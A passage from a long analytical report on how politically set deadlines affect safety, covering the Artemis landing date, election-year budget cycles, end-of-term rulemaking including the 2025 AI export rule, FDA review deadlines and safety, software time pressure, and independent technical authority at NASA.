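Isaacman's main safety argument is that flying infrequently is dangerous. Artemis II had hydrogen and helium problems much like those of Artemis I, and he blamed the gap of more than three years between the missions, because people leave and skills fade in that time. In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he rejected the idea that "more time, more money, and flying less" would make the work safer. He pointed out that the first Moon landing came nine months after Apollo 7 ended.

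The panel agrees with much of this, and its October recommendation included a steady pace of flights. The case for frequent flights supports launching every 10 months, but it doesn't require any particular flight to land. NASA could keep that pace and use Artemis IV for another rehearsal, perhaps in lunar orbit like Apollo 10, which flew two months before the first landing. That would probably delay the landing past January 2029.

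The program's own history is a better argument for the date. Trump's first administration built Artemis from the remnants of a program his predecessor had canceled (Pashankar, 2026, *Boeing’s moon rocket faces uncertain future under Trump’s NASA*). A new president could cancel Artemis too, and a landing before the handover might make that harder. Isaacman also has a supportive president and extra money from Congress, and he can't count on either after 2028. But Apollo's flights to the Moon ended after six landings, so a success may not protect Artemis for long.

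China is the reason NASA gives most often. Isaacman warned in February that "we don't have a lot of schedule margin here," and said in October that China would have a credible way to put astronauts on the Moon within three years. China might land early, and Artemis has been late so often that its managers may need an earlier target to have any chance of meeting a later one. But if China keeps to its public goal of landing by the end of the decade, NASA could land as late as the summer of 2029, after Trump's term ends, and still arrive first.

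## Pre-election spending and end-of-term rulemaking

Some large projects would fall near the end of a presidency by chance, so a Moon landing planned for those months can look political even if politics didn't influence its date. Economists have tried to measure how often politics influences timing by comparing government budgets in hundreds of election years with budgets in other years. Legal scholars have made similar comparisons for the rules that US presidents issue before leaving office.

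### Two theories of election-year spending

In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus published an influential model of how governments time economic policy around elections. Voters in the model judge a government by the economy but have short memories, so the last few months before a vote count far more than the earlier years. A government can usually reduce unemployment for a while, but doing so raises inflation later. It therefore stimulates the economy before the vote and fights the inflation afterward, when voters have time to forget before the next election.

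Nordhaus was writing about jobs and prices, but voters' short memories would also affect public works. Suppose that a new bridge adds 4 points to a government's support when it opens, and that this gain halves each year. A bridge opened on the eve of an election would add the full 4 points at the vote, but one opened three years earlier would add only half a point, so the government would try to time its bridges for elections.

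In Kenneth Rogoff's 1990 model, voters want a competent government but can't observe competence directly. They see their taxes and public services at once, but the results of investment only later. Even if voters aren't forgetful, a government can therefore try to look competent before an election by cutting taxes or expanding services, and pay for it by investing less. Competent governments lose less by doing this, so voters may learn something true about a government's competence even though the budget is distorted.

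Public investment should rise before an election on Nordhaus's assumption, at least for projects that can open in time, but fall on Rogoff's. Roads fit poorly into Rogoff's model because they count as investment, yet everyone can see a finished one. A government can also build them where it most needs votes. Whether voters can see the spending may therefore matter more than whether it counts as investment.

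### How large the cycle is

A political budget cycle is a regular change in spending, taxes or deficits around elections. *Political budget cycles* (Shi and Svensson, 2006) found that deficits grew by almost 1 percent of GDP in election years, with larger increases in developing countries. An earlier version of the work covered 91 countries, some of which were not democracies.

Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, objected that a government has little reason to court voters who can't remove it. They therefore limited their sample to 68 democracies, with data from 1960 to 2001. They compared each country's election years with its other years, controlling for the previous year's budget, income, trade, the age of the population and the state of the economy. Then they separated the countries that began holding competitive elections during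 the period from those that held them throughout.

| Election-year change, percent of GDP | Deficit | Spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 democracies | +0.35* | +0.09 | −0.25 |
| 36 new democracies | +0.87* | +0.75* | −0.15 |
| 32 established democracies | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.22 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The new democracies account for almost the whole effect. Brender and Drazen argue that this is because voters and journalists there have less experience of elections and less information about the budget, so they can mistake a spending spree for good government. Voters in established democracies are more likely to notice and punish it. The margin of error for established democracies still allows for a deficit increase of up to about 0.37 percent of GDP.

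Later work has made this division seem less clear. Klomp and de Haan (2013), in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, examined 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005 and found that elections hardly affected fiscal policy in most of them. The exceptions included both established and young democracies.

Selective reporting by researchers may have made the cycle look larger than it is. If 20 teams look for an effect that does not exist, using the usual 5 percent threshold, on average one of them will find it by chance. If only that team publishes, readers will see only the positive result. To check for this bias, Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, collected 1,037 estimates from 46 studies. They found little systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win reelection, and much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing that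 they do. The bias had shrunk over the previous 25 years. Another meta-analysis, of 88 studies, found that a small cycle remained after correcting for publication bias, so researchers still disagree about whether the average effect is small or close to zero.

The newest European estimates are relatively high. *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27* (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026) used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 and found that government spending, excluding interest on debt, rose by about 0.49 percent of GDP in the year before an election. Revenue did not change measurably. Quarterly data may explain some of the difference from the older results. In their main estimates, Brender and Drazen treated the whole calendar year as an election year even if the vote was in January, so they could include months of spending after the vote.

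Afonso and colleagues found that spending rose around regular elections but not around early ones held after a government fell. This is consistent with governments needing time to plan, and it suggests that a date known years in advance, like that of an American presidential election, gives them the best opportunity to raise spending. Public investment also rose, by a little under 0.1 percent of GDP, but the evidence was weak, and the effect disappeared when they looked at changes from one quarter to the next.

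Legal limits on spending do not necessarily remove the incentive. López-Villavicencio and Oriola (2025), in *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles*, studied European regions from 1995 to 2022 and found higher regional spending and lower income and wealth tax rates around national elections. Strong fiscal rules restrained the spending, or at least did not increase it, but encouraged governments to cut taxes instead.

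### When governments finish their projects

Total investment shows when a government spends money, which can be long before a project opens. *Now or later?* (Gupta, Liu and Mulas-Granados, 2016) found that public investment in 67 democracies grew fastest 28 months before an election, after which its growth rate fell by 0.7 percentage points a month. A government that wanted to open projects just before the vote would have to award construction contracts about that early. But the same slowdown would appear if, as Rogoff suggested, the government was moving money from investment into services. Researchers would need records of individual projects to tell these two explanations apart.

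In *Elections and Rural Road Construction*, Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri (2026) used data on 150,000 roads from an Indian program that connects villages to all-weather roads, one of the largest road programs in the world. They found that building increased before state elections. The federal government paid for the roads and set population thresholds for which villages qualified, so state politicians had less control than they would over their own budgets. The states also vote in different years, which helps separate the effect of an election from that of a good year for road building.

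In a 2024 version of the study, Basistha and colleagues followed each road from approval to completion. Approvals were about 40 percent above average in the fourth year of a five-year term, and completions peaked in the fifth. Politicians seem to have timed approvals so that roads would be finished before the election.

The roads finished before elections were no worse, no more expensive and no later than others, but politicians had made this somewhat easier by favoring roads that took less time to build. Districts with difficult terrain got fewer approvals before elections. The political date therefore hurt villages whose roads were harder to build, and a comparison of finished roads would miss this harm. The cycle was also stronger where more people were illiterate, which fits the idea that less informed voters judge politicians by what they can see.

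Indian voters may have longer memories than Nordhaus assumed. According to VoxDev, a website where economists summarize their research, voters in villages that received a road under the same program rewarded the national governing coalition with a 7.3 percent increase in its vote share. This increase seems to have lasted over two general elections. If that is typical, a government gains less than it may think by finishing a road in the last month before an election instead of a year earlier.

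Elections seem to have made African governments finish more of the projects they had started. Marx (2017), in *Elections as Incentives*, studied World Bank-funded projects that African governments carried out between 1995 and 2014. The completion rate for visible projects, such as roads, schools and water supplies, rose by 13 percent with each year closer to an election. It did not change for less visible projects in fields such as finance and agriculture.

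Governments did not start more projects before elections, so they apparently preferred finishing projects to starting them. Finishing a visible project raised the incumbent's share of the local vote by 13 percentage points. Marx also found that governments did not offset their pre-election effort by doing less in the years after the vote. Unfinished projects waste a great deal of money in poor countries, so political timing probably did some good in this case.

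Studies of local governments in Italy and Poland found similar patterns. Ferraresi, Rizzo and Secomandi found that Italian municipalities invested at least 26 percent more in roads in the year before an election than in the election year. The difference was 40 percent in places with many construction firms, possibly because mayors were seeking the votes of the firms' owners and workers. In *Does the Popularity of the Incumbent Mayor Matter for Investment Activity?*, Banaszewska (2026) examined 2,479 Polish municipalities over six elections and found that investment rose less before an election where the mayor had been more popular at the previous one. This is consistent with mayors spending partly out of fear of losing.

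### Coal mines during China's political meetings

A political date can also make officials more careful. Every Chinese province holds annual "two sessions," the meetings of its legislature and its political advisory body. Provincial leaders want calm during the meetings and care more about economic growth the rest of the year. In *The impact of political cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) compared monthly coal-mine accidents in each province from 2000 to 2010 and found that accidents and casualties fell significantly during the meetings.

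Nie and colleagues concluded that officials had achieved the reduction by restricting production, not by improving safety. Fewer miners underground means fewer accidents, but the danger returns when the mines resume full output. The restrictions still saved lives, unless the mines made up the lost production by working harder afterward.

Some of the decline may have been due to concealment. Mine owners and local officials in China have often hidden accidents or underreported deaths, and they would have had the most reason to do so during the meetings. But the decline was larger in provinces with more media exposure, where hiding an accident is presumably harder. It was also larger where the vice governor responsible for safety might be kept on for another term, which suggests that officials were protecting their careers.

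The vice governors slowed production because only an accident could embarrass them during the meetings. The managers of HealthCare.gov, by contrast, had to open the site by a promised date.

### Rules issued at the end of a presidency

Midnight regulations are the rules that an outgoing administration issues in its last months, especially between the election and the handover. In 2001, Jay Cochran of the Mercatus Center, a research group that generally favors less regulation, measured them by counting pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In his data, which went back to 1948, the page count after elections that changed the party in the White House averaged 17 percent higher than in the same months of years without a presidential election. Page counts are a crude measure, since one long rule can fill more pages than 20 short ones.

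The rise matters for quality because the same few people, at the White House budget office's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, review the most important rules before they come out. If the office normally spends 60 hours on each rule and receives 17 percent more rules, it can spend only about 51 hours on each without hiring anyone. Patrick McLaughlin, another economist who worked at Mercatus, reported in *Public Choice* in 2011 that reviews became shorter when more major rules arrived, notably at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency. A shorter review gives officials less chance to find mistakes, but McLaughlin did not measure how many they missed.

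The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, examined midnight rules in 2012 and found that most were fairly routine and had been in progress long before the election. Many came out late because officials were completing unfinished work or facing year-end deadlines set by a statute or a court. Cochran's figure is consistent with this. If an administration issues 117 pages where it would normally issue 100, only 17 of the 117, or about 15 percent, are beyond its usual output.

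Officials delay some of the remaining rules until after the election, when angering an industry or a group of voters does less harm to the president's party. They apparently held back health insurance rules for this reason in 2012. They rush to finish other rules before January 20 because the next administration can drop an unfinished proposal without explanation, and years of work may be lost.

Both reasons can apply to the same rule, though the main cause may be something else. The Labor Department published a rule on repetitive strain injuries at work in November 2000, a week after the election. The department had been working on the subject for about a decade, and Congress had repeatedly barred it from finishing, although the timing made the rule look rushed. Congress repealed the rule the following March.

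### What a successor can undo

New presidents of both parties have begun their terms by freezing their predecessor's unfinished rules. The effect of a freeze depends on how far each rule has moved through the rulemaking process.

| Stage of the rule on inauguration day | What the new administration can do |
|---|---|
| Not yet published | Withdraw it at once |
| Published but not yet in effect | Postpone it and reconsider |
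| In effect | Repeal it, usually through a new rulemaking that can take a year or more |

Congress can overturn a recent rule faster. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it needs a simple majority in both chambers if the president signs the resolution. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. A new Congress can also overturn rules that agencies submitted during roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. Presidents rarely sign resolutions overturning their own administration's rules, so the Act is mainly useful just after a new president takes office. Congress had used it only once before 2017, against the repetitive strain rule, and then overturned 16 rules in 2017 and 2018.

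These powers make the real deadline earlier. A major rule generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication, so an administration that wants one in force by January 20 has to publish it by about November 21. In May 2008 George W. Bush's chief of staff told agencies to finish their rules by November 1, with exceptions for extraordinary circumstances. An agency has to finish in the spring or summer of an election year to avoid repeal under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies under President Joe Biden published an unusually large number of major rules in April 2024, apparently for this reason. The threat of repeal may spread the last-minute rush over more months, or just make it happen earlier.

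### The January 2025 rule on AI exports

The Commerce Department announced one of Biden's most ambitious technology rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before he left office. That was too late to protect it from his successor. The rule sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries faced import limits, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely cut off.

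The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers an AI system learns during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the system on their own computers. The restriction covered only the most powerful models whose developers kept the weights private.

The Commerce Department could move quickly because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and consider comments first. It issued an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public comments, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of the requirements. The chip maker Nvidia complained that the administration had drafted the rule in secret and was imposing it in its last days.

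The administration had been tightening its controls on AI chips since October 2022, and news outlets reported in October 2024 that officials were considering limits for individual countries, so the policy was not a last-minute idea. The officials who designed the framework had an obvious reason to publish it before they left, but the date alone doesn't show whether hurrying made it worse. Critics objected mainly to its expected effects.

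On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries in the second group. Biden's officials had given companies four months to prepare, which also gave the next administration time to act before most of the requirements applied.

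The new administration could abandon the rule without Congress, and the exemption that had let the previous administration issue it without prior public comment made this easy. Repeal under the Congressional Review Act would have made it harder to write a similar rule later, and the department said it planned a replacement.

### From budgets and rules to launches

These studies make it more plausible that politics influenced the date of a particular launch, but they can't prove that it did. In the Indian program, about 140 roads were approved in the fourth year of a term for every 100 in an average year. Even if the election explains all of the extra 40, the other 100, or 71 percent, would have been approved anyway, so attributing the timing of any one road to the election would usually be wrong. The same caution applies to the missile interceptors that the Pentagon planned to field by September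 2004, especially because the average effect in established democracies is probably smaller than in Indian road building.

Politicians can also choose among thousands of roads and approve the ones that will be ready in time, while a program with only one or two untried designs offers far less choice. The finding that Indian roads did not get worse before elections is therefore weak evidence about a new spacecraft, which is more likely to have faults that its builders don't know how to look for.

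Rogoff's reasoning may apply to technology better than the budget figures do. Voters can't see on opening day that tests were skipped, so testing is like the investment a government cuts before an election. None of the studies of spending or rulemaking measured this directly. NASA's decision to cut the shuttle's spare parts while promising more flights fits the pattern, although it wasn't tied to an election.

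A hurried deployment is also harder to reverse than a hurried rule. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI export rule with an announcement, before most companies had to comply. Bush's successors inherited interceptors that were already in their silos and had faults that took years and a great deal of money to correct.

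## Whether hard deadlines help or harm

In 1991, when the FDA reviewed new drugs without enforced deadlines, the average review took 33 months. The agency then accepted deadlines, and by 2001 the average was 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got new treatments sooner, but researchers have argued since 2008 about whether the deadlines also let more dangerous drugs through.

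### The case for a fixed date

A deadline helps a leader concentrate money and authority on one project. Kennedy could tell Webb that other space programs would have to wait because the Moon landing had a deadline and they did not. A deadline also forces choices that engineers might otherwise put off, since another year's work can improve almost any design. CMS cut half the features proposed for HealthCare.gov's second enrollment period early on, when they were still easy to drop.

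Large projects also need a date that all their suppliers believe. Suppose five contractors each have an independent 80 percent chance of delivering on time. The chance that all five do is only about one in three (0.8^5). If the contractors doubt that the date will hold, each expects the others to be late and has less reason to hurry, which lowers the chance further.

The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available, and some evidence supports him. African governments finished more of their visible projects as elections approached, apparently without doing less afterward, so some of the earlier delay served no purpose.

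### The case against it

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a dilemma for regulators who work to deadlines. A missed deadline is visible to everyone immediately, and the agency is punished quickly and with certainty. The harm from a bad decision may take years to appear, so the damage to the agency's reputation is slow and uncertain. Officials under a deadline therefore have a reason to cut the work whose loss will take longest to show, which is usually testing.

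A deadline can also make people hide bad news. A contractor running late may keep quiet, hoping that another contractor will have to admit a delay first, a habit engineers call schedule chicken. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which researchers spent 19 months inside an internet start-up whose managers kept up a permanent sense of emergency. Quick decisions helped the company grow at first. Later its managers ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over good decisions, and the company went bankrupt. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news. Whether pressure keeps people from reporting problems may depend on what happens to those who do.

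Finally, a deadline rewards people for reaching whatever milestone it specifies. Putting unproven interceptors in silos met one president's goal, and starting reactors, most of which produced almost no heat, met another. A president can celebrate either milestone as if the whole system were ready.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within a set time. The limit for most drugs was 12 months at first and later 10. It is six months for priority drugs, such as those for diseases with no satisfactory treatment. No law requires the FDA to meet these goals, but it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees by missing them. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* lists the current goals.

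In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. For the deadline drugs, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

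The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The comparison group is therefore small, and it mixes easy drugs that reviewers finished early with troublesome ones that ran late. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion.

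In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues first showed that deadlines clearly changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, controlling for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year.

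| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company drops a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 6.9 means that if the FDA withdrew 1 percent of the drugs it approved at other times, it withdrew about 6.5 percent of the deadline drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last stage of a review, when the agency consults outside experts and writes the label. In a 2003 survey by HHS's inspector general, FDA staff had complained of a rush to finalize labels. A rushed label might omit a warning that would have kept the drug from patients it was likely to hurt.

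The FDA's economists continued to dispute the link. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for these, they found no robust or statistically significant link. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no link with the timing of approval. The critics had better data, but Lanthier and Nardinelli had written the FDA's 2008 letter disputing the original study. With only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings among the 219 drugs, the 2017 study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

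A JAMA study by Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract posted by katheride in a medical library's *Hot Topics*). Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (range 1.2 to 3.1), while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, perhaps because reviewers finish quickly when a drug raises few doubts. The results are also consistent with the FDA's objection that drugs still under review near the deadline were harder cases to begin with.

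Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months, although no rule tells them to. The researchers think reviewers want to finish pending work before the new year. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, though they were no more novel. Companies had not timed risky applications to fall due in December either, since American drugs whose reviews were due to end that month had no more adverse effects than usual. The American estimate is borderline statistically significant, and the evidence for the European one is stronger.

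Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. They multiplied 77 drugs by 1,200 adverse-effect reports each, treated 20 percent of the total as excess, and assumed that 7.6 percent of those excess reports involved a death. But a report is only a suspicion that the drug caused harm, so the estimate could be far too high. It also leaves out the patients the drugs saved, and the researchers say they can't tell whether faster approval did more harm than good.

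Anywhere from no increase in risk to a doubling seems more likely than the sevenfold figure from 2012. The deadlines may still have been worthwhile. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. The extra reviewers may have improved most decisions while the deadlines made some last-minute ones worse. These deadlines are also routine and unconnected to elections, and the FDA has to meet only 90 percent of them, whereas a president's single public date allows no such exceptions.

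### Time pressure in software

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software development. Most of the better studies found that people under pressure got more done but quality fell. The effects appeared most often in testing and other quality checks, which fits the earlier example of the late payment system. The usual cause of the pressure was a poor estimate of the work.

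Some experiments had results more favorable to time pressure. In one, 54 people reviewed software requirements and wrote test cases, and those under time pressure worked faster with no loss of quality. The tasks were short and well defined, unlike building an insurance exchange whose rules keep changing.

Results from real projects are mixed. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) studied 371 scheduled releases of eight open-source programs, using a tool that estimates the minutes needed to clean up the code. In half of the projects, untidy code built up faster as a release approached. The others showed no clear change, and the researchers found no evidence that the deadlines caused the difference. Untidy code is also a much less serious problem than a failed seal on a rocket.

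Frequent releases may help explain the variation. Many of these projects release a new version every month or so, and a feature that misses one release can go into the next. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that such soft deadlines reduce or remove the harm.

Edbert and colleagues describe two experiments in which software quality was higher when deadlines were more likely to be unrealistic. The theory behind them is that people take shortcuts to avoid looking incompetent. If everyone knows that many deadlines are impossible, missing one doesn't make a programmer look bad, so they can do the work properly and finish late. A president's promised date has the opposite effect because, even if it is just as unrealistic, missing it is a public failure.

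### Optimistic plans

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when nobody is pressing them. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, and only about 30 percent finished by their own predicted date. When asked to assume everything would go as badly as possible, they still predicted 49 days.

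A date based on an honest estimate is therefore likely to be too early as well. Most projects deal with this by finishing late. Kuutila and colleagues cite a finding that 60 to 80 percent of software projects do. A project with a hard deadline can't finish late, so it has to make up the missing time some other way. A hard deadline is safest when the person who sets it adds time to the engineers' estimate, as Kennedy did when he dropped 1967 as the target date on NASA's advice.

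### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main programs on the same questions. "Margin" means how much spare time the schedule appears to have had when the deadline was set.

| Program | Who set the date | Margin at the start | Could scope shrink? | Could anyone say no? | Could a failure be repaired? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Kennedy, on NASA's advice | About 2 years | Test flights could, the landing could not | NASA's managers | Not in flight | Three deaths on the ground; landing 5 months early |
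| Challenger | NASA, after promising frequent flights | None | Yes, by flying less often | Thiokol, under pressure from NASA | No | Seven deaths |
| Columbia | NASA, from an ordinary estimate | Apparently enough | Very little | Shuttle managers responsible for the schedule | No | Seven deaths; the deadline's role is uncertain |
| Missile defense, 2004 | Bush | Little | Yes | The Pentagon's leaders; its testers could only object | Slowly and expensively | Interceptors fielded with serious faults |
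| HealthCare.gov | HHS | Unclear; 42 months in all | Yes, but CMS cut too little | CMS and HHS leaders, who never formally discussed it | Yes, except stolen data | Failed at once; mostly repaired in 2 months |
| COVID-19 vaccine before the election | Trump, informally | None under the FDA's rule | No | The FDA and the companies | Unused doses could be discarded, injections could not be undone | Authorized 38 days after the vote; worked well |
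| Reactors by July 4 | Trump | Little for each reactor, but 11 designs for 3 places | Yes, to almost no power | Energy Department officials, who also had to meet the goal | Mostly, at low power | Four on time; no reported accident |
| Artemis landing in 2028 | Trump | Months at most | Yes, by dropping the second landing | NASA's managers; the safety panel only advises | Not on the Moon | Undecided |

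Who set the date matters less than one might expect. Presidents chose the dates for Apollo and the reactors, while NASA's own managers set the date that worried Columbia's workforce. A generous margin at the start may not last, since NASA used up Apollo's two-year margin and CMS wasted much of its 42 months.

Almost every program had someone with the formal power to refuse to go ahead, but what that person risked by refusing varied. Thiokol risked annoying its main customer, and CMS would have broken the White House's promise. The FDA also faced heavy pressure, but losing public trust by approving a bad vaccine would have damaged it more than a quarrel with the president. The drug companies feared the same loss of trust, so both had good reasons to wait.

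Cutting scope helped when the tests still matched what the program delivered. If a reactor runs at 10 watts, nobody has to show that it can survive 30 million watts. The Pentagon also started with fewer missile interceptors than it eventually wanted, but that didn't make it any easier for each one to hit a warhead in space.

### When a failure can be repaired

Reversibility explains more of the differences than any other column. Let *p* be the chance that more testing would find a serious fault, *L* the extra loss if the fault appears after launch instead of before, and *D* the loss from waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. If *L* is twice *D*, the agency should wait only if *p* exceeds 50 percent, but if *L* is 100 times *D*, it should wait whenever *p* exceeds 1 percent.

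A website is usually close to the first case, and a crewed rocket to the second. Under this rule, CMS should still have delayed HealthCare.gov because a serious fault was almost certain.

A failure is repairable in practice only if people notice it before it does much damage. The FDA can withdraw a drug at any time, but among the products in Downing and colleagues' study that had a safety event, the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Many patients would have taken such a drug by then. The hidden faults in the missile interceptors posed a similar problem.

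One program can contain both kinds of decision, as Operation Warp Speed did with manufacturing and injections. Taking the bigger gamble on manufacturing seems to be the main reason the program was fairly safe despite its speed.

### How far to trust the comparison

Eight cases are too few to prove any of this. Even if each of the five conditions in the table had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, so several explanations will fit the same eight outcomes. Hindsight also affects the answers, because managers who would look independent after a success can easily seem to have been unable to say no after a disaster.

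The cases are also famous, mostly because something went very wrong or very right. Suppose 5 of 100 programs with political deadlines fail badly, and historians write about all 5 failures but only 5 of the successes. Half of the programs in their books will have failed, ten times the true rate. Little-known successes and moderately bad results are both missing from the famous cases.

Apollo 8's safe return and four uneventful reactor tests are weak evidence that the risks were low, because a good outcome may be due to luck.

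Comparisons within one agency are more convincing because fewer other things differ. CMS did better in its second year, which suggests that a deadline alone doesn't ruin a project. But the Missile Defense Agency took more care with an airborne laser that it did not have to field by 2004, which suggests that the 2004 deadline did harm.

The Pentagon eventually canceled the laser, which also shows what can happen without a deadline. Programs that drift lose their supporters, and the money already spent may produce nothing. Cancellation can still be right if the technology won't work.

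## Keeping launch decisions independent of political dates

Officials who refuse to launch on a promised date need some protection from the person who promised it. Governments have tried several kinds of protection. A determined leader can get around all of them, but some force the leader to do so publicly.

### Criteria published in advance

An agency can publish its conditions for launch before anyone knows whether the system will meet them. Leaders can still lower the standard later, but outsiders will see them do it. The FDA kept its two-month follow-up rule for COVID-19 vaccines this way, although the health department's leaders could legally have overruled it.

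Published criteria also settle who has to prove what. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's managers had reversed the burden of proof, as Thiokol's managers had before the Challenger launch. NASA's managers expected engineers to show that the foam had endangered Columbia but refused their requests for images that might have shown it. If a program has to demonstrate that it meets a published standard, missing evidence counts against launching.

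Criteria give much less protection if managers can quietly waive them. By 2003 NASA's list of critical shuttle parts had 4,222 entries for failures that could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Many of these waivers were unavoidable because some parts, such as the wings, could not have backups. But NASA had not reviewed more than a third of the waivers in ten years, so it could not know whether its reasons for accepting those risks still held.

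Even strict criteria cover only the dangers somebody foresaw. A leader can also choose easy criteria at the start, as Trump did when his order set criticality as the only goal for new reactors.

### A separate technical authority

At the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle program's managers controlled its schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers. The program also paid for NASA's safety staff and decided how much of their time to buy. The accident investigation board recommended giving control of the technical requirements and waivers to an independent technical authority, an office that does not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

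The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy. In the SUBSAFE program, which the Navy began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, a program manager can't change a safety requirement without approval from both the office responsible for it and the office that checks compliance. Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion organization, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is impressive, but the Navy has run many similar reactors for decades, while political deadlines usually apply to something new.

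The Air Force has a similar check. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research company, examines each rocket and certifies in a letter that it is ready. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this check and 14.6 percent for commercial launches, though differences between the rockets may explain part of the gap.

In late 2004 NASA gave its chief engineer a role in approving shuttle launches, with a budget and managers separate from the shuttle program's, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). It later extended the idea to its other programs. Technical authorities approve any change to or waiver of the requirements they own, and their funding does not come from the project (NASA, 2013). Managers in their NASA center's engineering organization sign their performance appraisals, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. A project manager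 who is running late therefore can't cut a technical authority's budget or give them a bad review.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might still break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

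Griffin's reasoning rested partly on a political deadline four years away. President Bush had ordered NASA to finish the station and retire the shuttle by 2010, and Griffin argued that waiting would only cause a worse rush later. Discovery launched on July 4 because of bad weather on the days before, not because of the holiday, and returned safely.

NASA had improved since 2003, in that the objection reached the top and Griffin took public responsibility for rejecting it. But its technical authority could not stop a launch that the administrator wanted. In 2002, a task force had proposed a stronger check, in which an independent safety office, NASA and its contractor would each hold a "key" to every shuttle launch, and any of the three could stop it. The Board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that an independent office should be able to halt preparations.

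The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is now concerned about technical authority, among other areas, according to NASA's summary of the panel's latest annual report. One reason, SpaceQ reported, is that NASA increasingly buys human spaceflight as a service, which makes it less clear who is accountable for safety. The provider designs and owns the vehicle, and NASA has fewer experienced engineers to check it.

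The panel also asked NASA to require prompt declarations when something goes wrong. NASA had just taken more than a year and a half to classify the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner, whose thrusters failed in orbit, as its most serious type of mishap.

### Outside advisory panels

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968 in response to the Apollo 1 fire. The original law required it to review the safety studies and plans "referred to it" and to advise NASA's administrator about hazards. It could have up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA. The panel has no power to stop a launch, so NASA can go ahead against its advice without having to override it.

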